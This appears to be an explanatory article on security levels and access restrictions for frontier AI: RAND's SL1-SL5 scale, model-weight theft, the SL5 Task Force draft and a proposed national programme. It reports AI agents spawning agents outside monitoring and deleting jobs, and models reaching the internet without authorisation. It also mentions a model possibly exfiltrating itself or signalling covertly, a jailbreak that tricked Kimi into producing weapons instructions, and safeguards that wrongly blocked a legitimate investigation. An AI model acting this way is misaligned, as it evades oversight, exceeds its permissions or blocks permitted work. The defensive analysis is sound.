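# Security levels and access restrictions for superintelligent AI: protection against theft and tampering, and the risk of concentrated power

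## What is to be protected, and from what

Security levels and access restrictions for superintelligent AI are proposed ways to protect AI systems far more capable than today's and to limit who may use them. A security level grades the defences of a developer (a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models) by the strongest attacker they would probably stop, from amateurs to the best-resourced intelligence services. Access restrictions let some people use a system, or some version of it, and exclude others. Supporters want to keep dangerous abilities away from thieves, saboteurs and terrorists. But a system that almost nobody can steal or use could give the few who can use it great power over everyone else.

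### Superintelligent systems

A superintelligent system is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else therefore does not qualify. *Hyper intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineering society IEEE, sets the same requirement with the phrase "virtually all domains". Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they manage tasks that no single person could, they are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them. He left open what a superintelligence would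 run on and whether it would be conscious.

Researchers do not agree that any existing system is superintelligent. The proposals for guarding such a system are extrapolated from present models, and some of what is true of those models may not be true of it.

American official usage now obscures this. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the order for now gives the new terms the existing legal definition of AI, so it changes only the name. In December, three US cybersecurity agencies used "SI frontier models" to mean the latest models of American companies, in a statement summarised in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026). Simon Coghlan, a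 lecturer in digital ethics quoted in The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, objected that the term exaggerates what current AI can do.

The question is nevertheless pressing in late 2026, because governments already treat the abilities of present models as a security matter. On 2 December those three agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said they expected advanced hacking abilities to reach the general public within the year despite developers' efforts to hold them back, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in a share-offering document that it "may imminently" meet its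 own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *AI #193*. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argued in November lectures that there could soon be billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything, though this is one expert's forecast. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published the lectures as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. The defences look modest. The Financial Times reported in December that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels defined by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

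### Model weights

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. Before training, a language model's weights produce gibberish. During training, a computer feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold the model's abilities, such as translating Greek or finding a flaw in a web browser.

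Powerful AI models are expensive to produce. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. For the most powerful current models, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) cites billions of dollars, along with specialist staff and vast computing infrastructure. But the finished model is a file, and anyone who copies it gets the model without paying to develop it.

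According to RAND, a thief would need only two things besides the weights. One is the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights connect, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words). At that price, a thousand dollars buys about 150 million words of output. A superintelligent system might need far more hardware than GPT-4 did, in which case a thief without a large data centre would gain much less from the theft, though a state would probably have one.

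A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on protection against the most capable states, pointed out that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training the developer put in before release. The developer also cannot recall a copy once it is out. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time. It cites a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

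Weights are the easiest part of a model to guard, which is one reason so many proposals centre on them. RAND expected the weights of leading models to fill terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice and block than a small one. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from sources that are already public.

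Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. After that, as RAND observed, there is no value in securing any particular copy. Safeguards do not last long on such models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model altered so that it stops refusing requests. Open-weight models also have legitimate uses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it.

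### Four kinds of protection

People who call a model "secure" may mean any of four things. The example of Larkfield, an invented developer with one very capable model, helps to distinguish them.

The first is confidentiality, which means that nobody outside Larkfield obtains a copy of the weights. RAND's scale covers only this kind of protection, against theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. Larkfield could keep the weights confidential while running its model as a chat service for millions of people. Users would send text to Larkfield's computers and get text back, and the weights would never leave the building. Larkfield could also publish everything the model can do without giving up confidentiality. The weights could even stay confidential after a saboteur had corrupted them during training.

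Integrity means that the model remains as Larkfield intended and nobody has secretly changed the weights, the training data or the software around them. Suppose Larkfield trains its model under close supervision, then publishes the weights with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Anyone who downloads the weights can confirm that they are genuine, so Larkfield has kept integrity but given up the rest. The checksum proves only that the file is the one Larkfield released, and it would still match if someone had tampered with the training data beforehand. In discussing integrity, Thiergart worried about covert sabotage that takes effect gradually, which could make a developer's models underperform and use up its resources long before anyone noticed.

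Control over access means that Larkfield decides who may use the model and for what. It might admit forty hospitals, check the identity of every doctor, and log each request. These measures don't protect the file containing the model's weights. If Larkfield's researchers keep working copies of the weights on their laptops, as Thiergart said in 2025 still sometimes happened at real developers, a thief could steal a copy without going through any of these checks.

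Secrecy, finally, means that outsiders do not know that the model exists, or do not know what it can do. Larkfield could finish its model, tell nobody, and use it for its own research. Using a model inside the developer's own organisation is called internal deployment, and it can happen whether or not the public has access to the same model. Larkfield could keep the model secret from outsiders while letting every employee use it for anything, copy it anywhere and edit its training data without a second person's approval. A developer can also keep only an ability secret. In December 2026 the US agencies confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries about cryptography, but The Paypers noted that the agencies did not name the cryptographic systems affected.

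So Larkfield can take the measures for any one of the four and neglect the other three, but a failure in one can still undermine another. A thief who has the weights can run them without Larkfield's permission, so vetting the forty hospitals restrains only the hospitals. Use of a model can also lead to copying. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so a customer who never has access to the weights may still copy some of the model's capabilities.

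Secrecy and confidentiality are the pair that people most often confuse, but a developer can maintain one without the other. An independent evaluator can learn what Larkfield's model does by testing it on Larkfield's premises, without having a copy of the weights. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December for evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reported. A developer could agree to that and guard its weights as closely as before, so the need to prevent theft does not by itself justify withholding information from the public.

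### The adversaries

Criminals mostly want money, and they might sell Larkfield's weights, demand a ransom for them, or use the model for fraud and hacking. Their tools can be inexpensive. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. It also lists Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In Microsoft's case, a hacking group called Lapsus$ took source code.

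Insiders already have the badge and password that an outside criminal has to obtain. Thiergart recalled an engineer at Google, a company with a good reputation for security, who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. An insider may not have planned any wrongdoing when hired. RAND's list of ways to reach the weights includes bribes and extortion as well as placing a candidate in a job. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

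Foreign states have more people, money and patience than anyone else. RAND cites an FBI director's remark implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers, and notes that most advanced intruders operate for years before anyone discovers them. Thiergart argued that a rival that has caught up with American developers would gain less from stealing their models and more from sabotaging them, so confidentiality alone would be a poor defence when the race is closest. A developer's own state can also be an adversary. RAND warned that securing weights is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

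Another group consists of users, often with valid accounts, who try to make a model do what its safeguards forbid without stealing its weights. A successful attempt is usually called a jailbreak. Mindgard, a company that tests AI defences, jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by interfering with its built-in instructions and convincing it that it was running in a safe test environment. CBS News reported that the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. If Kimi had run only on Moonshot's computers, Moonshot might have noticed and closed the account, as Anthropic did when it found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Guarding the weights makes this kind of supervision possible but does not replace it.

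The developer's own leaders are a difficult threat to defend against, since they usually decide how to defend against all the others. Larkfield's chief executive can order a change to the model, reserve the best version for himself, or keep its abilities from the public, and a defence built to stop unauthorised people will let him through because he is authorised. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will soon be so capable that he worries it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", which includes his own. The same essay calls for strong security standards to protect model weights. The two positions can be consistent, but security standards do nothing about the worry over who is entrusted with AI, and they may make it easier for insiders to seize power if nothing else checks them.

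Thiergart advised developers to treat their AI systems as a new type of insider threat, because a misbehaving system would already be running inside the data centre that holds the weights.

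## Security levels and the attackers they are built for

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts hacking and spying operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each level is a prediction about how attacks would turn out. A developer is at SL3 if it can probably stop OC3 operations from stealing its weights, and at SL4 if it can probably stop OC4 operations too.

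### Five classes of attacker

An operation's class depends on the attacker's money, expertise, staff, infrastructure, and any existing access to the target. RAND combined these into a single scale, on which each class has all the capabilities of the classes below it. The classes are points on a continuum, so real attackers will often fall between them.

| Attackers | Matching level | Typical operations |
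|---|---|---|
| OC1 | SL1 | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | SL2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups that put only moderate effort into a target |
| OC3 | SL3 | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
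| OC5 | SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Each class describes an operation rather than an attacker, so one attacker can appear in several rows. According to RAND, the leading states can each mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how badly a state wants its model. A state that believed a rival had a superintelligent system would presumably make that system one of its top targets.

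OC3 is the most varied class, including both resentful engineers and foreign crime syndicates. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a similar investment. The measures against each overlap only partly, so a developer at SL3 needs both sets.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. Four of the list's nine categories concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. Another four cover eavesdropping and similar unusual access to networks, physical entry, the supply chain, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The ninth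 is specific to AI and includes distillation. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the great majority of the vectors against real systems. For a few, it relied on experts who knew of secret cases or thought a new method would probably work.

The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). When RAND (2024) announced the report, it gave the example of an attacker trying to find and exploit an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

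These percentages describe one operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences, and "success" means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. A theft that needed three independent steps, each with an 80% chance, would succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Repeated attempts make success more likely. If ten unrelated amateurs each had a 10% chance, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both calculations assume that the steps or attempts are independent, but in real attacks they often aren't. Ten amateurs who all try the same known flaw, for example, will probably all succeed or all fail.

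RAND used the ratings to decide which defences belong at which level. A defence against a vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that vector. For eight of the 38 vectors, OC1 to OC3 attackers scored 1 but OC4 or OC5 attackers scored higher, so a developer can reach SL3 without any specific defence against those eight. The experts also adjusted the lists by hand, mainly to add overlapping layers of defence in case one failed.

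### One developer at four levels

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, starts at SL1. It rents computers from a reputable cloud provider whose data centres have physical security. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, new employees get basic security training, and Larkfield encrypts the weights as best it can. RAND thought that a company at this stage should buy standard security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than remove them. Larkfield can now stop a hobbyist. But SL1 doesn't require it to keep the weights off laptops, and a professional hacker looking for any careless company may be able to steal them.

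At SL2, Larkfield keeps the weights only on servers and tracks every copy. Staff need a physical security key for sensitive actions, guards control entry to the data centre, outside specialists test the defences, and someone qualified is always available to respond to an incident. Most of these measures are common, but applying them everywhere is difficult, and RAND's main concern at this level is a weakness that everybody has overlooked. The professional hacker will probably move on to an easier target. An engineer who is allowed to use the weights and has a grudge against the company may still succeed, because RAND does not include insiders among the threats that SL2 addresses, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

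To reach SL3, Larkfield has to change how its researchers work. It cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who remain work through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Staff and automated systems watch for unusual behaviour, and searchers sweep the premises for unauthorised devices. Larkfield also hires an elite team to attack it, gives that team access to its designs and code, and has it act as a malicious employee would. RAND advises defenders at SL3 to assume that the attacker already has some access or ability they did not expect, so it asks for two independent layers of security. These measures will probably stop the engineer with a grudge and the crime syndicate, but probably not a foreign intelligence agency, which may hold a stock of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about)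 and may be able to use the eight vectors that SL3 does not cover.

At SL4, Larkfield protects critical points with specialised hardware instead of trusting software and general-purpose hardware. It uses confidential computing, which shields data even while a processor is working on it. It vets its investors, gives its security team the authority to refuse compromises, and maintains four independent layers of protection. Its hardware also limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief with a connection of 100 megabytes a second could copy them in under six hours. A limit of one megabyte a second would stretch that to about 23 days, giving Larkfield much longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others said they would be ineffective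 and severely disrupt legitimate work.

Larkfield would then resist most routine state operations but not a state's top-priority ones. Resisting those requires SL5, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024.

### The 2026 control set for SL3

RAND's 2024 lists consist of short labels, such as "insider threat program", which two companies could interpret very differently. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed a standardised set of 262 controls, or specific security requirements, for SL3. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The SL3 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them for developers to put in place step by step within six to twelve months.

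If that estimate is right, a developer below SL3 is held back more by a lack of money, staff or willingness than by a lack of technology. RAND had made a similar point in May 2024, when it listed measures that developers should prioritise, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. None was widely used at the time, but RAND thought all were feasible within a year.

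### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, two and a half years after RAND's list, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with security assessments of the companies.

Anthropic objected to how the newspaper described the assessments. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a brief second-hand account, Anthropic said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Without that access, assessors cannot check much of SL3, including how many people can reach the weights, whether anyone reads the access logs, and what the last team of hired attackers found. Anthropic spoke only for itself, so it is unclear what the assessors saw at OpenAI.

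The rating has some independent support. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic had also conceded part of the point in its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, an appendix says Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop theft by cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which tie safeguards to what a model can do and do not correspond to RAND's numbered levels. Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, as out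 of scope. It added that no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop these attackers.

Because Anthropic excludes states, it is below SL4 by its own account. It also excludes sophisticated insiders, which bears on SL3 because RAND requires an SL3 developer to stop insider threats. How far Anthropic falls short depends on whom it counts as sophisticated. If the term covers only people trained and equipped by a foreign intelligence service, Anthropic could still meet most of SL3, but if it covers any senior engineer who understands the systems, the gap is large. So there is good evidence that Anthropic could not withstand a capable state, and weaker evidence about whether it is at SL3 or just under it.

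OpenAI has said less. It told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In ProtoThema's paraphrase, it neither accepted nor disputed the rating. In July 2025 it had reportedly tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). More recently it has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). Such recruitment fits RAND's advice that SL4 security teams need people with experience of state attackers, but it does not show how much of the rest of SL4 is in place.

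Rosen said better protection could slow development because it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had already postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to", Gupta reported.

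### Is a level a measurement or a judgement?

Parts of Larkfield's security can be measured. An auditor can check whether its weights are stored only on servers, whether two people must approve access, and how fast data can leave the building. At SL4, RAND also wants developers to try to extract their own weights, both by hand and automatically, which produces countable results.

But RAND defines a level by an outcome, namely that a certain class of attacker would probably fail. Its list of measures is the experts' estimate of the minimum needed for that outcome, so Larkfield could complete the list and still lose its weights, or protect them well by other means. RAND called its benchmarks guidelines and warned against treating them as a compliance regime. For the feasibility scores, RAND settled on what it called a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a strict average, because some experts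 gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed too about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A developer's track record cannot settle these disputes, because the best attackers often go unnoticed for years. The absence of any known theft from Anthropic or OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that their defences work.

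Secrecy makes it even harder for outsiders to judge security. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and a list of the only programs allowed to run. RAND puts strict lists of that kind at SL4, so Anthropic appears to have some measures from that level, though it has reportedly not reached a lower one. But Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, ai.rud.is noted. It has reason to hide its weak points from attackers, and an expert with access could still check them in private. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic body, can request an external review of the report, but as of August it had not done so, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

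### Does the weakest component set the level?

RAND warned that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. For example, better software does not stop a thief who can bribe an administrator.

An invented example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a thief can try nine independent routes to Larkfield's weights, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 17% (1 − 0.98⁹). If Larkfield neglects one route and the chance there rises to 50%, the total rises to about 57%. Even if Larkfield then made the other eight routes perfectly safe, the thief would still succeed half the time.

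If a thief must defeat two independent layers along the same route, with a 10% chance of defeating each, the chance of defeating both is only 1%. A strong layer can therefore make up for a weak one. This is why RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3 and four at SL4. The benefit disappears if the layers share a flaw, for example if the same administrator's account can switch them all off.

An organisation's weak points tend to be at its edges, as recent incidents at Anthropic show. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a digital key to several models. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. In another case, an employee's AI agent started further agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, outside Anthropic's automated monitoring.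 The company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). No weights were stolen in these incidents, and ai.rud.is reports that the contractors never reached any. But RAND lists contractors, misconfigured systems and unmonitored accounts among the ways attackers can get in or the things to control.

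Rating a whole company with a single number can obscure such differences. RAND considered five settings in which a developer must protect a model: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and use on a customer's own computers. Larkfield might meet SL3 in its public service and only SL2 in its research department. If both hold a full copy of the weights, Larkfield as a whole is at SL2, because a thief will target the research department.

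### Does a level slip when attackers use AI?

A developer's security level can fall even if the developer changes nothing. Each level is defined by the class of attacker it can stop, and those classes depend partly on staff and expertise, which AI can now supply. If AI lets a criminal group do work that used to require an intelligence agency, defences that once stopped nearly every criminal group will stop fewer of them. RAND's scores are estimates of what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially.

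The best-documented example so far is a 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations, some of which the hackers breached. AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, according to Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*, which cites Anthropic. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, so the campaign is not an example of amateurs matching a state's abilities. But it suggests that a state can run more operations with the same number of people, and so could closely target more companies than before. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found more generally that attackers with AI could work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. In those cases, Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable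 or Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against hacking.

Defenders could also use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. But according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expected in its August report that defenders' position would worsen, because models' abilities are improving faster than defences mature. The report gives two other reasons, neither of which depends on cleverer attackers. Developers keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which creates more places to attack. They are also restricting other ways to obtain a model's abilities, through stricter customer checks and protection against distillation, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

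Physical barriers should hold up better against more capable attackers than defences that rely on attackers lacking time or skill. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows a brilliant attacker as much as a mediocre one, provided that the attacker cannot get around it, and someone still has to enter a locked room to reach what is inside. The highest attacker category on RAND's scale, OC5, covers today's best-resourced states. An attacker with the help of a superintelligent system might exceed it, and the scale has no security level for defending against such an attacker.

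## Withstanding the most capable states

A developer at SL5 could probably keep its weights from a state that had made stealing them a top priority. No developer has reached SL5 yet. The most detailed plan for reaching it comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 and includes security engineers from leading AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the group's standard, claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" such a state.

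They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of anything public, and access that a state has built up over decades. They mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that by then, a model's economic value comes more from the research it does inside the company than from serving customers. Their design relies heavily on this assumption because it doesn't allow for outside customers.

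RAND's scale covers only theft. The draft also aims to prevent sabotage and keep systems running, and it covers research software, training data and model outputs as well as weights. Each developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection. The draft does not yet include measures designed for a model that tries to copy itself out of the building, which Thiergart and colleagues leave to a later version.

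### A closed network with enclaves inside it

If Larkfield, the invented developer, adopted the draft, it would build a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system, and would train, study and use its best model there. It would keep the model's weights in weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of computers within the network. Each enclave would sit in a single building and run only programs that Larkfield had tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers couldn't run improvised code there. When the model itself wrote and ran an experiment, it would do so in a confined environment outside the enclave that held no weights.

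An office in another city can join the network if it follows the same building rules. The link between the two sites passes through at least two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers. An encryptor scrambles everything leaving a building so that only its partner at the other end can read it. If a state knows a secret flaw in one supplier's device, the other should still protect the traffic, unless both suppliers bought the same faulty part. Thiergart and colleagues, who took the idea from the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two", are still unsure whether any number of encryptors can protect a long-distance line from a state.

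The rules for enclaves are stricter. No network may connect two enclaves directly, and any large data transfer must be made on encrypted drives. Developers that now spread one training run over several sites might have to stop doing so, or find a method that needs only occasional deliveries of data.

Chips need their own protection because the weights have to be unencrypted while a chip computes with them. The draft calls for chips that can block access from the computer they are plugged into, in case an attacker has taken it over. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement because they rely on a separate processor for part of their protection. Commercial chip makers also don't design against physical attacks.

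Nobody outside Larkfield could use a model in this network. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running a model for users at all at SL5. Under the draft, the developer could do so only for people in its own secure rooms. Larkfield could presumably still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres.

### Buildings and staff

Every computer on the network, and every desk with access to the network, must be in what the draft calls a Red Zone. The rules for these rooms come from US government standards for places that handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken enclosure that also muffles sound. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and so are windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind them.

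Computers that process the weights sit in shielded racks, because a spy can recover information from the faint radio signals that electronics give off. The shielding cuts those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might be able to vary these signals to communicate covertly.

Larkfield's own security chief would certify the building. Whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance, compared with government accreditation, is another of the draft's open questions.

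Each job gets one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office work up to custodian of the weights. All staff fill in a private version of the long background form that the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and their referees. From the middle level up, staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Custodians also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

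A private company can search only the records it is legally allowed to see. Thiergart and colleagues think such searches may not be enough against a state, and that developers may need classified contracts or new laws. But Thiergart considered government clearance too slow for the AI industry. Clearance is also a problem for the industry's many technical staff who are not US citizens, some of whom may be irreplaceable.

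### A limit on outgoing data

RAND already recommended hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4. In the draft standard, such a limit is the measure meant to keep working after a thief has got past every other defence undetected. The draft doesn't specify a number for the limit, so all the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose Larkfield's model has one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 93 days at 1 megabit a second, or about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection.

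If Larkfield's monitoring had a 2% chance each day of detecting a transfer in progress, it would catch the 93-day theft about 85% of the time (1 − 0.98⁹³) and the 2.2-hour theft about 0.2% of the time.

But useful work has to get out as well. If Larkfield opened the model to the public and 100,000 people at a time each received 200 bytes of text a second, or about 35 words, the service would send out 20 megabytes a second. In about 14 hours, it would emit as much data as the whole weights file. Larkfield couldn't set the limit below that rate without cutting people off. If only 500 of its own researchers used the model at the same rate per person, they would need 100 kilobytes a second, and the same volume would take about 116 days.

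A thief who hid the weights inside ordinary answers, at one stolen bit in every hundred that the public service sent, would need about 58 days instead of 14 hours. But engineers routinely shrink models by storing each parameter less precisely, and a thief who accepted half a byte per parameter would need only half the time.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and that a developer needs other controls if it isn't. They suggest ways to reduce the traffic, such as deleting a model's working notes and sending only the answer. If the notes are nine times as long as the answer, this cuts the traffic by 90%.

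Automated research could bring the problem back. If Larkfield ran 100,000 copies of its model as researchers, they might send as much data out of the enclave as the public service would. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the strongest model send only high-level plans out of the enclave, for less capable models outside it to carry out.

The limit therefore protects a lightly used system better than a heavily used one, which gives a developer a security reason not to release its best model. The limit does not protect a training method that fits into a few lines of code.

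### Why the standard starts with the slow parts

This first draft leaves out many of the controls that SL5 needs, including most of those in existing government rules for high-security systems. It concentrates on controls that take years to put in place, rather than those a developer can add in a week, such as tighter password rules. For example, a working data centre is hard to rebuild as a shielded enclosure. Chip makers also have to include security features in a design before manufacturing begins, so Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to demand those features while the chips are still being designed.

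The aim is for developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the group, gives three to six months. Larkfield would pay early for the building and the chips, then work much as before until it needed the rest of SL5. It wouldn't have to judge now whether or when superintelligent systems will arrive.

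But Larkfield would have to anticipate the need. If it decided only after testing a finished model, the weights could spend up to six months behind weaker defences, and stronger ones would come too late if a state copied the weights in that time. The target date may also be too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

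### A national programme

RAND's 2024 report said that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community (the intelligence agencies, the military and the departments that work with them). *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by the report's first-named author, Sella Nevo, explains what that help could consist of.

Some of what SL5 requires is not commercially available. Thiergart and colleagues note that the highest grade of encryptor is available only to the government and its contractors. According to Nevo, the US government has also held back some of its technology for protecting hardware against tampering. Commercial testers cannot reproduce state hackers' most advanced techniques, and companies have no intelligence service to warn them of a foreign state's plans.

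Nevo proposes a sprint of two to three years, coordinated by the White House. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs do what their designers intended. Other agencies would share anti-tamper technology, trace where components come from, and design background checks for AI staff. These checks might require exceptions to employment law, for which there is a precedent in nuclear regulation. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and deception, and developers would have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found.

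The largest item is a data centre. The government would first study whether one is feasible, then build small pilot sites that could run a model but not carry out its main training. A pilot site could also house a model in an emergency, if securing it turned out to be critical after it was trained, which would help with the six-month gap. The full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

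Nevo doubts that the market would produce this protection by itself. A company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its models. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw for use in a war, for example, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't. These are good arguments for public funding, or for rules that bind every developer, but weaker arguments for public ownership, because the government could pay for SL5 or require it while leaving the buildings privately owned. If the government owned them, officials would physically control the place where the strongest models run.

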